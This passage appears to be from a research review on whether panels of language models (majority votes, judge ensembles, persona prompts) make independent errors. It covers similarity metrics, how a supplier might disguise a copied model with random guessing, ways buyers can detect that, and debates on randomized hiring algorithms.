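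In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5% and well below the roughly 98% that 15 independent voters with the same average accuracy, about 75%, would have reached. But the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so a buyer who couldn't tell which model was best would have done better with the vote than with a model picked at random. The best single model is a demanding comparison because identifying it takes an answer key, and part of its lead on one test may be luck.

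Voting can help even when the effective number of votes is low. The 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE*, which checked product descriptions, had an average error correlation of 0.36 and were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, close to Kohli's figures. Their majority vote beat every individual configuration, and an expert who reviewed 100 of their unanimous verdicts overturned none. The headline accuracy of 95.0% is somewhat inflated, because the study accepted most labels without human review when the panel agreed with them.

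The difference may lie partly in how evenly matched the members are. Chen formed all 455 possible panels of three from 15 models. On a hard benchmark, the majority vote scored on average 10 points below the panel's best member, since two weaker models could outvote a strong one. When Chen mixed models of similar accuracy, three of them beat three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points. On a mathematics test, the gain was smaller and could have been due to chance.

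Selecting for low similarity without regard to accuracy can therefore backfire. Turkmen and colleagues compared several ways of choosing a panel of models for medical questions. One method rewarded accuracy but penalised similar answers. The third model it chose ranked 11th of 12 for accuracy, and the panel's error rate levelled off at about 17.3%. Their own method, which also accounted for how the models' errors were related, reached 16.3%.

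Li and colleagues started from panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two members. In all eight cases, at least one swap raised both the panel's accuracy, by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and a measure of its diversity. The judges they removed were strong but redundant. Li and colleagues chose and scored the panels on the same questions, so the gains might be smaller on new ones. Tieman and Markou avoided this problem by testing the panels they chose by compression score on ten separate benchmarks. Those panels gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten.

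### When the count rises and the panel gets worse

Kohli calculates that halving φ from 0.39 to 0.20 would raise the count from 2.2 to 3.5 and close about half of the shortfall. The shortfall would shrink that much only if φ fell because the judges had become better at catching each other's mistakes. Random answers can also halve φ, for reasons given in the next section.

Suppose each of the nine judges replaced a quarter of its MNLI answers with a random pick from the three labels. Their average accuracy would drop from 67.5% to 59%. But φ would also fall, to about 0.20, and the count would rise to about 3.5, as if the panel had gained more than one independent judge. The random answers contain no information, so no voting rule could be more accurate with the new answers than the best rule could be with the old ones.

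The count should therefore appear alongside the panel's accuracy and that of its best member. Comparing the panel with its best member can still mislead if a supplier has weakened the members. Nine copies of a model that gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right are worth one vote, and the panel is right 70% of the time. If each copy guesses at random on a quarter of the questions, the count rises to about 1.7 and each copy's accuracy falls to 65%. The panel stays just under 70% because the vote averages out most of the noise. It now beats its best member by almost five points, but the buyer has gained nothing. The panel has to beat the best single model the buyer could use instead, whether or not that model is a member.

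The count can also miss differences between panels that nobody has tampered with, because it depends only on pairs of models. Here are two panels of three models, tested on 1,000 questions:

| Questions on which | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| all three models are right | 280 | 370 |
| exactly one is wrong | 630 | 360 |
| exactly two are wrong | 0 | 270 |
| all three are wrong | 90 | 0 |
| **the majority is right** | **910** | **730** |

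Every model in both panels is 70% accurate, and every pair shares 90 errors, exactly as independent models would. φ is therefore 0, and both panels are worth three votes. Panel 1 is much better for a majority vote, but Panel 2 is better if something else, such as a program that tests code, can pick out the right answer, because one of Panel 2's models always has it.

Chen's main measure is the share of questions that every model misses. A system that has to choose one of its members' answers can't be right on those questions, so its accuracy is at most 100% minus that share, or 91% for Panel 1. Pairwise correlations predict this limit poorly in large groups. For 67 models on a set of mathematics problems, a standard statistical model based on the average correlation predicted that all of them would fail on 2.1% of the problems, but they all failed on 5.2%.

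### What an outcome test requires

Outcome tests need a correct answer key. If the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong, which looks like a joint failure. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* traced the difficulty of some of its hardest questions to similar problems. Two relied on a document the models had not seen, and one had an answer option that gave a percentage as thirty in words and ten in figures.

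The tests also need many questions, because good models rarely all fail at once. Chen's figure of 5.2% comes from 17 of 330 problems, and its 95% confidence interval is 3.0% to 8.1%. On a multiple-choice science test, 52 models never all failed on the same question, but with only 130 questions the true rate could still be as high as 3%. To be 95% confident that a group fails together less than once in 1,000 questions, a buyer would need about 3,000 questions with no joint failures.

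Multiple-choice tests can also hide joint failures. Chen took 79 of the science questions and asked them again without the answer options. At least one model had answered each question correctly in multiple-choice form, but without the options all the models failed on the same 10. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model is likely to guess the right answer, so a panel that looks safe on a multiple-choice test may be much less safe when people ask questions in their own words.

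Some errors also do more harm than others. When a panel reviews code, approving a faulty program is usually worse than rejecting a sound one. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used votes from 28 models on four tasks to show that the best voting rule depends on how serious each mistake is relative to the other and on how the models' errors are correlated in each case. In *SynthAVE*, 235 of the panel's 630 errors were of the more serious kind, in which it approved a product detail that the description did not support. A buyer who worries about false approvals should count how often the judges wrongly approve the same thing, since they can share that mistake even when their overall error correlation is low.

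## Whether added randomness makes models independent

Random answers lower the correlation between models' errors, as the example of the nine judges showed, and a supplier can add them with very little effort. Which questions the model answers at random determines how far each similarity score falls and whether the buyer gains anything.

### Copied answers and independent ones

Klein and colleagues interpret error consistency as the probability that one model copies another. Suppose two models have the same accuracy, and on each question the second copies the first with probability c and otherwise answers independently. Their error consistency is then exactly c.

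For example, if two models are each right 70% of the time and the second copies 60% of its answers from the first, they always match on the copied answers. On the rest, they are both right or both wrong 58% of the time, like any two independent models with this accuracy. The observed agreement is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.58 = 0.832, and the score is (0.832 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.6.

A score of 0.6 doesn't prove that anyone copied anything, since shared training data could produce the same overlap. Nor does the result offer a supplier a cheap disguise. The answers that are not copied must be as accurate as the copied ones, and a supplier who can produce those already has a second good model. Guessing is the cheap substitute, but it lowers accuracy, so Klein and colleagues' more general formula applies:

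error consistency = c × [1 − a₁² − (1 − a₁)²] / [1 − a₁a₂ − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)]

Here a₁ is the original's accuracy and a₂ is the copy's. The fraction after c equals 1 if the two accuracies are the same, or if the original gets exactly half the questions right, whatever the copy's accuracy. Klein and colleagues therefore advise anyone comparing several systems with one reference to use a test on which the reference gets half the questions right. On such a test, guessing can't lower the score by more than the share of answers it replaces.

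### A copy that guesses on a fifth of the questions

Suppose model A gets 700 of 1,000 four-option questions right, and a supplier sells a copy of it modified to pick an option at random on 20% of the questions. All the figures for A and its copies are calculated from the metrics' formulas, not measured.

1. The copy's accuracy is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 25% = 61%.
2. A and the copy are both right or both wrong on 88% of the questions, compared with 54.4% expected by chance. Their error consistency is (0.88 − 0.544) / 0.456 = 0.74.
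3. They choose the same option on 85% of the questions, and CAPA's chance level is 46.6%. CAPA is (0.85 − 0.466) / 0.534 = 0.72.

The guessing copy's raw disagreement with A is 15%, the same as model D's. Model D corrects 75 of A's errors and makes 75 new ones. The guessing copy corrects only 15, by luck, and makes 105 new ones.

More guessing lowers the scores further. If the copy guesses on half the questions, its error consistency with A is 0.41 and its CAPA is 0.39, but its accuracy is only 47.5%. If it guesses on every question, it is useless as a model, but both scores are correctly 0 because its answers are independent of A's.

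### Identical models that are unsure

CAPA can also be 0 for two identical models. Suppose both give each of four options a probability of 1/4 on every question. Their observed agreement is 4 × (1/4 × 1/4) = 1/4. Their chance agreement is 1/4 × 1/4 for the right option plus 3/4 × 3/4 × 1/3 for the wrong ones, which is also 1/4, so CAPA is 0.

Goel and colleagues wanted two identical models to score higher when they are confident than when they are unsure. A score of 0 is accurate if the models draw their answers at random.

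CAPA calculated from reported probabilities is misleading if each model always gives its most probable answer. Suppose model A gives one option a probability of 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each, and its most probable option is right on 70% of the questions. A and an exact copy of it then have a CAPA of only 0.26, even though they give the same answer every time and so always fail together. A supplier who controls the reported probabilities could lower CAPA by making them more even, without changing a single answer. Calculating CAPA from the answers the buyer receives avoids this problem and gives the exact copy a score of 1.

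### Guessing where the original is wrong

Guessing is harder to detect when it doesn't lower accuracy. Suppose the copy repeats A's answer on the 700 questions A gets right and guesses on the 300 A gets wrong. The copy gets 75 of those 300 right by luck, so its accuracy rises to 77.5%. On the other 225, it picks A's wrong answer 75 times, so error agreement falls from 100% to a third, which is the chance level. Joint failure falls only to 75%, because both models are still wrong on 225 of the 300 questions that at least one of them misses.

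Someone who looked only at error agreement would conclude that the two models make unrelated mistakes. The copy would also score higher than the original on an accuracy test.

This copy is an idealisation, because building it requires knowing which of A's answers are wrong. That knowledge would be far more valuable to a supplier than a disguise, since every disagreement between the two models would expose an error by A. In practice, the supplier would have to guess where A is unsure from a signal such as the probability A gives its answer.

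With four options, guessing on a group of questions raises accuracy only if A is right on less than a quarter of them. If A's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that answers given a 60% probability are right 60% of the time, a supplier cannot find such a group from the probabilities alone, because A's most probable answer always has a probability of at least 25%. Models sometimes perform worse than chance, as on the 35 expert-level questions in the voting experiments by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, but a supplier would have to recognise such questions in advance. Answer probabilities can also mislead. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found a case in which high answer probabilities went with correct answers when a model's reasoning mode was off and with wrong ones when it was on.

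A more realistic copy guesses only on the questions A is unsure about and repeats A's answers on the rest. Suppose A is unsure about 400 questions and gets 160 of them right, and gets 540 of the other 600 right.

| Second model | Right answers | Error consistency | CAPA | Joint failure | Error agreement | A is wrong when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, guessing on a random 20% | 610 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 70% | 89% | 30% |
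| Copy, guessing where A is unsure | 640 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 57% | 50% | 60% |
| Copy, guessing only where A is wrong | 775 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 75% | 33% | 100% |
| D, a partly different model | 700 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 60% | 100% | 50% |

The copy that guesses where A is unsure looks less like A than model D does on all of these similarity measures. It is also more accurate than the copy that guesses anywhere, which makes it a better disguise.

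The last column matters to a buyer who wants a model to review A's answers. A is wrong on 30% of all questions and on 30% of those where the first copy disagrees with it, so checking the answers on which they disagree is no better than checking A's answers at random. Disagreement with the second copy is useful, since A is wrong in 60% of those cases. But it only shows where A was unsure, which the buyer could have learned from A's own probabilities without paying for another model. When the second copy disagrees with A, it is right only 20% of the time, compared with 50% for D.

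### What temperature does in practice

A model sampled at a higher temperature still favours high-probability answers, so it is not guessing at random. If a wrong answer has a very high probability, raising the temperature may hardly change the result. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, starts from the observation that a model with a fixed prompt repeats its systematic mistakes whatever the random seed.

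*Social Chain of Thought* (Coburn, Sanner and Silver, 2026) measured the effect of varying temperature in a medical diagnosis system that builds a panel of specialists from a single model and has them discuss a case and vote. For pairs of specialists with the same persona, based on Qwen-2.5-32B, the correlation between errors was 0.690 when the two shared a temperature and 0.677 when their temperatures differed. The first figure comes from only seven pairs, and its 95% confidence interval (0.645 to 0.737) contains the whole interval for the second (0.665 to 0.689), so the difference could easily be due to chance.

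The panel's results hardly changed either when Coburn and colleagues tried five combinations of temperatures on 570 cases. The panel listed between 58.4% and 60.8% of the correct diagnoses with Qwen, and between 60.0% and 61.3% with a model from Google's Gemma family. They also asked a single Qwen model for a diagnosis 35 times and combined the answers by majority vote. The combined answers included 53.7% of the correct diagnoses, compared with 53.1% for one attempt, but the share of listed diagnoses that were correct fell from 47.2% to 40.3%.

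Models that reason before answering may benefit even less from random sampling. Althoubi took 74,944 samples on five benchmarks, using the same models with reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. This was also true in all nine comparisons limited to problems both modes got wrong, so the increase was not only because reasoning left different problems unsolved.

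These experiments suggest that ordinary sampling does little to hide the similarity between models. A supplier who wants a much lower similarity score would have to add guesses deliberately, and buyers have several ways to detect or limit them.

### Setting an accuracy floor

The simplest defence is to reject models below a minimum accuracy. If the minimum is 65%, a copy of A can guess on at most 11% of questions, chosen at random, so its error consistency stays at about 0.85. This defence works less well against a copy that guesses where A is unsure. Each of those guesses reduces accuracy less, so the copy can guess on a third of the test and still reach 65%, which lowers its error consistency to about 0.66.

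The accuracy floor should be close to the accuracy of the buyer's existing model. If that model is right 90% of the time and the floor is 70%, a copy of it can guess on 31% of the questions, which lowers its error consistency with the existing model to 0.37. The more accurate the existing model is, the more room a low floor leaves for random guessing. A floor cannot exclude an ideal copy that guesses only on the questions the existing model gets wrong, because that copy is more accurate than the existing model.

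### Asking the same question many times

If a copy guesses afresh each time, a buyer can recover its usual answer by repeating the question and taking the most common reply. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a lower bound on how often this works, for K independent replies to a question with n possible answers:

P(the vote returns the most common answer) ≥ 1 − (n − 1) × exp(−Kγ²/2)

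Here γ is the gap between the probabilities of the most common answer and the runner-up. The copy that guesses 20% of the time gives A's answer with probability 85% and each other option with probability 5%, so γ is 0.8. With 20 replies, the bound is 1 − 3 × exp(−6.4), or 99.5%. On a 1,000-question test, the buyer would recover A's answer to nearly every question, and the two models' similarity score would return almost to 1.

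This doesn't work where the copy always guesses, because all four options are then equally common and γ is 0. Repetition still shows that the copy has no consistent answer to those questions. If its answers vary on exactly the questions A gets wrong, that is a reason for suspicion, although the answers of a model that isn't a copy may also vary on questions that other models often get wrong.

Repeated queries are more useful for measuring similarity than for improving answers. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested voting with four models by making each request about legal documents three times and taking a vote among each model's answers. Voting tripled the cost and changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points. One model, Gemini-3.5-Flash, gave the same answer all 12 times for each of the 30 items.

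### Correcting for unreliable answers

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem. People don't answer a questionnaire the same way every time, and this random variation makes two traits look less related than they are, an effect called attenuation. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide for psychologists who study language models, gives the resulting limit on correlation. A test with a reliability of 0.40 cannot correlate above √0.40, or about 0.63, with a perfectly measured outcome, however closely the two are really connected.

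Charles Spearman's correction for attenuation reverses the effect:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of model 1 × reliability of model 2)

A model's reliability is the correlation between its right and wrong answers on two runs of the same test. For A and the copy that guesses afresh on 20% of the questions:

1. The observed correlation between their errors is 0.75.
2. A always gives the same answers, so its reliability is 1. The copy's is 0.565.
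3. The corrected correlation is 0.75 / √(1 × 0.565) = 1.00.

The correction therefore exposes the copy completely. It also exposes the ideal copy that guesses only where A is wrong, which an accuracy floor would not exclude, by raising the correlation from 0.82 to 1. For the copy that guesses where A's confidence is low, it raises the correlation only from 0.60 to 0.73, because the guesses have erased some of A's right answers along with its wrong ones, and no statistical correction can recover the erased answers.

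*From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) compared the relationships between psychological traits in people's answers with those in answers generated by language models. The models' relationships looked stronger, but correcting for noise in the human data alone brought the ratio between the two down to about 1 for all the models, so much of the apparent difference had come from people's inconsistency.

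A buyer who wants to know how often two products will fail together in use needs the uncorrected correlation, because it describes the noisy answers the buyer will receive. The corrected correlation is for finding out whether the products would still look different without the noise. It is an estimate, and on a short test it can come out above 1.

### Noise that stays the same

A supplier can defeat both repetition and Spearman's correction by fixing the noise for each question. For example, a program could calculate the "random" choice from the exact text of the question. The copy would then make the same guesses on the same 20% of questions every time. Its reliability would be 1, so the correction would leave its correlation with A at 0.75.

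Gemini's identical answers show that consistency is not evidence of cheating, so the buyer has to change the questions. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes test-retest reliability, which compares repeated runs of one prompt, from parallel-forms reliability, which compares differently worded prompts with the same meaning. According to the paper, both kinds of test are still needed when the temperature is set to 0.

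When the buyer rewords a question, the supplier's program makes a new choice. The correlation between the copy's results on the original and reworded tests then falls to 0.565, the same as with fresh noise. The buyer can use that figure in the correction. Changing the order of the options would have a similar effect if the program chooses by letter.

Some honest models are sensitive to small changes of wording, so a low correlation between answers to the original and reworded questions doesn't prove that someone added noise. The new wording must also leave the difficulty unchanged, or the comparison will mix the effects of wording and difficulty. A more careful supplier could tie the noise to the question's meaning, so that a paraphrase gets the same wrong answer as the original. The buyer would then need new questions on the same subject. But noise that survives every rewording is no different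 to the buyer from an error the copy makes consistently. The remaining defence is to count how often the copy has the right answer when A does not.

### When scattered errors help a vote

Randomness sometimes improves accuracy. When the answer with the most votes wins, wrong answers do less harm if they are spread over several options, as *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) notes for repeated sampling. *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026) tested this on 500 multiple-choice mathematics questions. A higher temperature made a single answer less accurate but improved the result of a vote among three or five answers.

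How much voting helps depends on which answer the model gives most often. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. A single reply is usually wrong, but a vote among many replies is almost always right. If the model instead gives one wrong answer 45% of the time, a large vote will almost always choose that answer, even though 40% of the replies are still right. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) points out that more samples then make the error look more certain. Voting removes the randomness in the model's answers but keeps its preference for one answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

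Scattering can also help a panel that contains duplicates. Suppose a panel of five consists of A, two copies of A and two other models. On some question, A is wrong and the two others are right. If the copies repeat A's answer, that wrong answer wins three votes to two. If the copies instead guess at random among four options, the right answer wins 56% of the time, ties for first place 38% and loses 6%. The noise helps, but removing the copies would help more, because the right answer would then win two votes to one every time.

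Random variation between a model's attempts is most useful when something other than a vote, such as a program that tests code, can pick out a good answer. A model that solves a coding problem on 20% of its attempts will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time. For this purpose the variation is real diversity, even though all the attempts come from one model. It doesn't help with a problem the model never solves. A copy of the model that guesses at random would also add almost nothing, because a random string of code is very unlikely to pass the tests.

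### Randomness as a remedy for exclusion

Some philosophers and computer scientists recommend randomness in hiring and lending for a different reason, to stop a shared screening algorithm from rejecting the same person everywhere. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 4 million applications screened by one vendor's algorithms. Of the people who applied to ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, which is more than expected by chance.

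Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that a single arbitrary rejection usually wrongs nobody, but that arbitrarily shutting someone out of a whole sector requires justification. Correcting the mistakes directly is impossible because an algorithm that could identify the people it had misjudged would not have misjudged them. They therefore recommend spreading the errors. An employer would keep several classifiers that all meet a minimum standard of performance and pick one at random for each decision.

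Suppose two classifiers are equally accurate, but one wrongly rejects Juan and the other wrongly rejects Alice. If four employers all use the first, Juan is rejected four times. If each employer picks a classifier at random, Juan and Alice each have a 1 in 16 chance of being rejected by all four. The employers still make four mistakes in total, but the mistakes are usually split between Juan and Alice.

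Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, propose lotteries in which people with stronger claims have better chances. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who held that a slightly weaker claim should not leave a person with no chance at all. A full lottery might sometimes favour someone with a very weak claim, so they also consider a partial lottery, which gives half the places to the strongest candidates and raffles the rest among those near the cut-off. In one simulation, where each employer accepted a quarter of the applicants, the partial lottery lowered the expected benefit to employers by about 2%. With more than two employers, it cut the share of people rejected by every employer by over 20%. On real Swiss unemployment data, a similar lottery for places in support programmes lowered the measured benefit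 by 0.8%.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be left without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. In their example, three candidates apply to two firms that each hire one person. If all rankings are equally likely, a given candidate is left out in 2 of the 6 possible rankings under a shared algorithm and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings under separate ones, so the chance is a third either way. They also doubt that fairness requires a lottery when some candidates are better qualified, and note that a shared algorithm can include randomness.

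The two sides are partly counting different outcomes. One person can receive several interviews or loan offers, so spreading these out increases the number of people who get at least one. But a person usually takes only one full-time job, so spreading out job offers mostly changes who is hired. Hedden and Raghavan accept that an interview may have some value in itself, but think this value is often small if the candidate doesn't get the job.

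Randomness is also unsuitable for some decisions. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice because each defendant is entitled to a judgment on the facts and is not competing for a limited number of acquittals. People may also resist lotteries in other settings. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of research on arbitrary decisions in machine learning, cites a 2024 finding that people affected by automated decisions strongly dislike randomness in them.

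Creel and Hellman's proposal also depends on having classifiers that differ. If an employer picks at random from five copies of the classifier that rejects Juan, Juan is rejected whichever copy is picked. Adding random guesses to each copy would give him a chance, but it would also give unqualified applicants a chance and lower the quality of the employer's choices. Picking from different classifiers of equal accuracy avoids that loss of quality, so an employer who wants to spread errors fairly still has to find out whether the classifiers make different errors.

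## Whether prompts and personas make one model into several

Developers can also make copies of a model behave differently by giving each one its own system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before every question. The prompt may assign a profession, a personality or a way of working. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same.

Designers of multi-agent systems, in which several copies or models work on one task, hold that assigning roles brings out different reasoning. Critics reply that copies with the same weights have the same gaps in their knowledge, so they will mostly make the same mistakes. The two sides disagree largely about why models make mistakes. A role can sometimes lead a model to use a relevant fact that it learned but would otherwise leave out of its answer, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned.

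### The case for roles

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, describe a group by its number of effective channels, K, which counts only sources of information that do not repeat one another. In their model, the share of the original uncertainty that remains is at most

(1 − α)ᴷ

where α is the chance that a new channel uncovers missing evidence. If α is 0.3, one channel leaves at most 70% of the uncertainty and four leave at most 24%. Ten copies that reason identically still count as one channel. If roles make them reason differently, K rises.

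To test this, Yang and colleagues gave groups of agents either uniform or varied personas. On grade-school mathematics problems, varied personas raised the accuracy of a vote among eight agents from 90.5% to 93.7%. When eight agents debated instead, varied personas raised accuracy from 75.4% to 85.7%. Although debate gained more, it was still less accurate with varied personas than a vote was with uniform ones.

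All the groups drew on the same three small models from different developers, so the agents already differed in more than their personas. The experiment supports adding personas to a mixed group, but it doesn't show that personas can replace the mix of models. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports a study in which discussion improved forecasts in groups of different models but not in groups built from one model.

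 The study did not measure whether the mixed groups' errors were actually more varied, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* points out.

### Five specialists from one model

Coburn and colleagues tested the effect of roles directly, using a medical panel in which one model played all five specialists. Each specialist listed possible diagnoses, challenged the others' lists and ranked the candidates. Coburn and colleagues measured how closely the specialists' errors matched from case to case.

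| Model | Same persona | Different personas |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.690 (0.645 to 0.737) | 0.648 (0.633 to 0.662) |
| Gemma 4, 26B version | 0.667 (0.628 to 0.710) | 0.644 (0.616 to 0.670) |

The 95% confidence intervals, in brackets, overlap for both models, so the true effect could be close to zero. The measured effect is also small. The formula for the effective number of votes gives 1.33 for five Qwen agents with the same persona and 1.39 for five with different personas.

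Yet the panel had higher recall than a single answer on seven of the eight models tested, by 4.4 to 12.3 percentage points. Recall is the share of a case's correct diagnoses that appear in the final list, and each case in this test has two to seven. Two specialists can therefore do equally badly on a case and still help each other. If a case has four correct diagnoses and each specialist finds a different two, each misses half, but their combined list is complete. A majority vote on a single answer doesn't have this benefit, because most of the voters have to be right about the same thing.

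Longer lists also raise recall. Precision, the share of listed diagnoses that are correct, fell for five of the eight models. F1, a score that combines precision and recall, fell for four, including both Claude models. With GPT-5.4 nano, recall rose from 48.8% to 60.8% while precision fell from 42.8% to 35.7%, which implies that the panel listed about 50% more diagnoses. But with Qwen-2.5-32B both recall and precision rose, so longer lists cannot fully explain the gains in recall.

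Recall also rose with the number of specialists. With Qwen-2.5-32B, one specialist working through all the rounds alone reached 47.6%, below the 53.1% of a single plain answer, while three specialists reached 56.2% and five reached 60.7%. As the previous section described, asking the plain model 35 times did not close the gap. But Coburn and colleagues did not run five specialists with identical personas through the same rounds, so the benefit of different roles can't be separated from the benefit of more participants.

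On average across four of the models, a single answer missed every correct diagnosis in 89 cases, and the panel found at least one in 48 of those. A second attempt by the single model would probably also have found a correct diagnosis in some of these cases, because the comparison includes only cases where its first attempt failed. Still, the result fits the designers' view that a single answer often leaves out information the model has. The specialists' errors are also correlated, which is consistent with the critics' view that they do poorly on the same cases.

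### A skeptic, an advocate and an expert

Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tested roles on the yes-or-no task of deciding whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat judged each claim, discussed it and judged it again. The skeptic looked for contradictions and missing support, the advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and the domain expert checked details such as names and quantities. The six datasets contained 1,950 claims.

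| Pair | Lowest error correlation on any dataset | Highest | All datasets together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic and advocate | 0.288 | 0.983 | 0.516 |
| Skeptic and expert | 0.405 | 0.867 | 0.645 |
| Advocate and expert | 0.671 | 0.927 | 0.858 |

The skeptic's errors differed noticeably from the others' on two datasets, so a role can change which questions a model gets wrong. This helped the panel little, because the advocate and the expert were usually wrong on the same questions and their two votes decided the verdict. The skeptic's veto applied only when no two agents agreed.

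A low correlation between a skeptic and an advocate doesn't necessarily mean that they contribute different information, however. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 claims by how well supported they seem:

| Model's impression | Claims | Actually supported | Advocate | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 400 | 360 | accepts | accepts |
| Unclear | 200 | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| Weak | 400 | 40 | rejects | rejects |

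Each role makes 180 errors, and they share only 80, which gives an error correlation of 0.32. Two identical skeptics would have a correlation of 1. But the two roles rely on the same impression of every claim and differ only in how they treat the unclear ones. When they disagree, each is right half the time, so no way of combining their verdicts can beat the 82% accuracy of either role alone. The prompts lower the correlation but give the panel no new way to tell true claims from false ones.

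Ji's other results suggest that much of the roles' effect was of this kind. In the second round, agents mostly repeated points from the first. Ji also used an automated search to rewrite the roles' prompts, and compared the original panel with seven alternatives on 120 new claims. The best alternative raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2%. The gain came from seven claims on which the original panel had declined to give a verdict. The improvement was no longer statistically significant after Ji corrected for the number of alternatives tested.

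The panel misjudged the remaining 49 claims under every version of the prompts. Forty of them were supported claims that it had rejected. No vote among the seven alternatives could have done better than the best of them, because the others got nothing right that it got wrong. This is good evidence that further rewording of these three roles would have helped little, but the search covered only one model and one voting rule, and a different kind of prompt might have corrected some of the 49 errors.

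The study can't show whether the panel was better than a single judge, because Ji compared it with GPT-5 mini, a different model. Depending on the dataset, the panel did anywhere from 8.5 percentage points better to 4.4 points worse. On the dataset with the largest gain, the panel did 1.3 points worse when Ji used a reasoning model as the single judge instead.

### New personas or new models

A panel of three judges can use one model with three prompts or three models with one prompt. *SynthAVE* compared these options on its task of checking product descriptions, using seven model families and three substantially different prompts. The average error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

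| Panel | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One judge | 88.0% |
| One family, three prompts | 89.9% |
| Three families, one prompt | 91.8% |
| Seven families, three prompts | 95.2% |

New prompts helped, but half as much as new model families did for the same number of judges. The gain from prompts may also depend on how much they differ. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, rewording the prompt barely changed the effective number of votes.

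Some personas may diversify errors more than others. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) asked three models which of two stories was more like a third. Each model answered as 31 personas. Eighteen were "practitioners" with a defined approach, such as a literary critic or a psychoanalyst, and 13 were lay people, such as a taxi driver or a pirate.

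The practitioners' errors had an average correlation of 0.388, compared with 0.461 for the lay personas. Upravitelev and colleagues describe the practitioners' errors as 19% less correlated, but the reduction is 16%; the lay figure is 19% higher than the practitioners'. Practitioners were slightly less accurate individually, at 71.0% against 71.7%, but their majority vote was slightly better, at 76.0% against 75.3%. The designers would predict this pattern, but with only 200 questions, a gap of 0.7 points is between one and two questions.

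Voting across all 31 personas raised Qwen's accuracy from 69.1% to 74.3% and Gemma's from 71.9% to 74.5%. Part of this gain may not come from the personas, because voting also smooths out chance variation in the answers. When Upravitelev and colleagues asked the same persona the same question ten times, it gave its most common answer only 82% of the time on average.

They also searched for the best group of eight personas. The winning group scored 82.0% on the questions used to choose it but only 70.5% on new questions, where a vote of all the personas scored 70.25%. The chosen group's apparent advantage was almost entirely luck, an example of the regressional variant of Goodhart's law.

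Different models can also have highly correlated results. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 everyday calculation problems and found that correlations between their results ranged from about 0.38 to 0.65. The top of that range matches the correlation between Coburn and colleagues' specialists, which all came from one model. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but using different models clearly doesn't guarantee independent errors.

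*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of changing the prompt and changing the model on a much larger scale, with more than 10 million responses from seven models. The models were told a user's age, gender or ethnicity in six ways, including through a name, a direct statement and an earlier conversation. Results from different cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96, while results from different models correlated at 0.68 to 0.88.

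This suggests that the choice of model matters more than how a prompt conveys a persona, but it is weak evidence about panels. The personas described the user, not a role for the model to play. The six cues were also meant to convey the same facts, so their strong agreement is unsurprising. And the correlations are between average results, such as how often a model advised seeing a doctor, not between errors on particular questions.

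### Personas that describe mistakes they don't make

One way to test whether a prompt can change a model's errors is to ask the model to act as a careless thinker. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test, comparing 473 people with seven simulated populations of 471 personas each, built from four models. Each persona's prompt specified its personality, how much it enjoyed thinking, and its level of cognitive reflection, which is the tendency to question a first impression.

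The personas filled in personality questionnaires much as instructed. Across the seven populations, the assigned levels accounted for 74% to 96% of the variation in the answers.

The study measured reflection with questions that often lead people to a particular wrong answer, such as "How much dirt is there in a hole three feet deep, wide and long?" Many people calculate 27 cubic feet, but a hole contains no dirt. Fewer than 10% of the people got full marks on either of two such tests. In all four populations built from Claude Sonnet 4.6, every persona got full marks on both, including those whose prompts described them as unreflective.

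The other three models did fall for some of the tricks, and their scores partly followed the assigned level. But between 49% and 85% of their personas still got full marks, and most of the rest got nearly everything wrong, whereas people's scores were spread more evenly. Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to matching which questions tempted people most. How often the personas fell for the tricks depended on the model and its reasoning settings.

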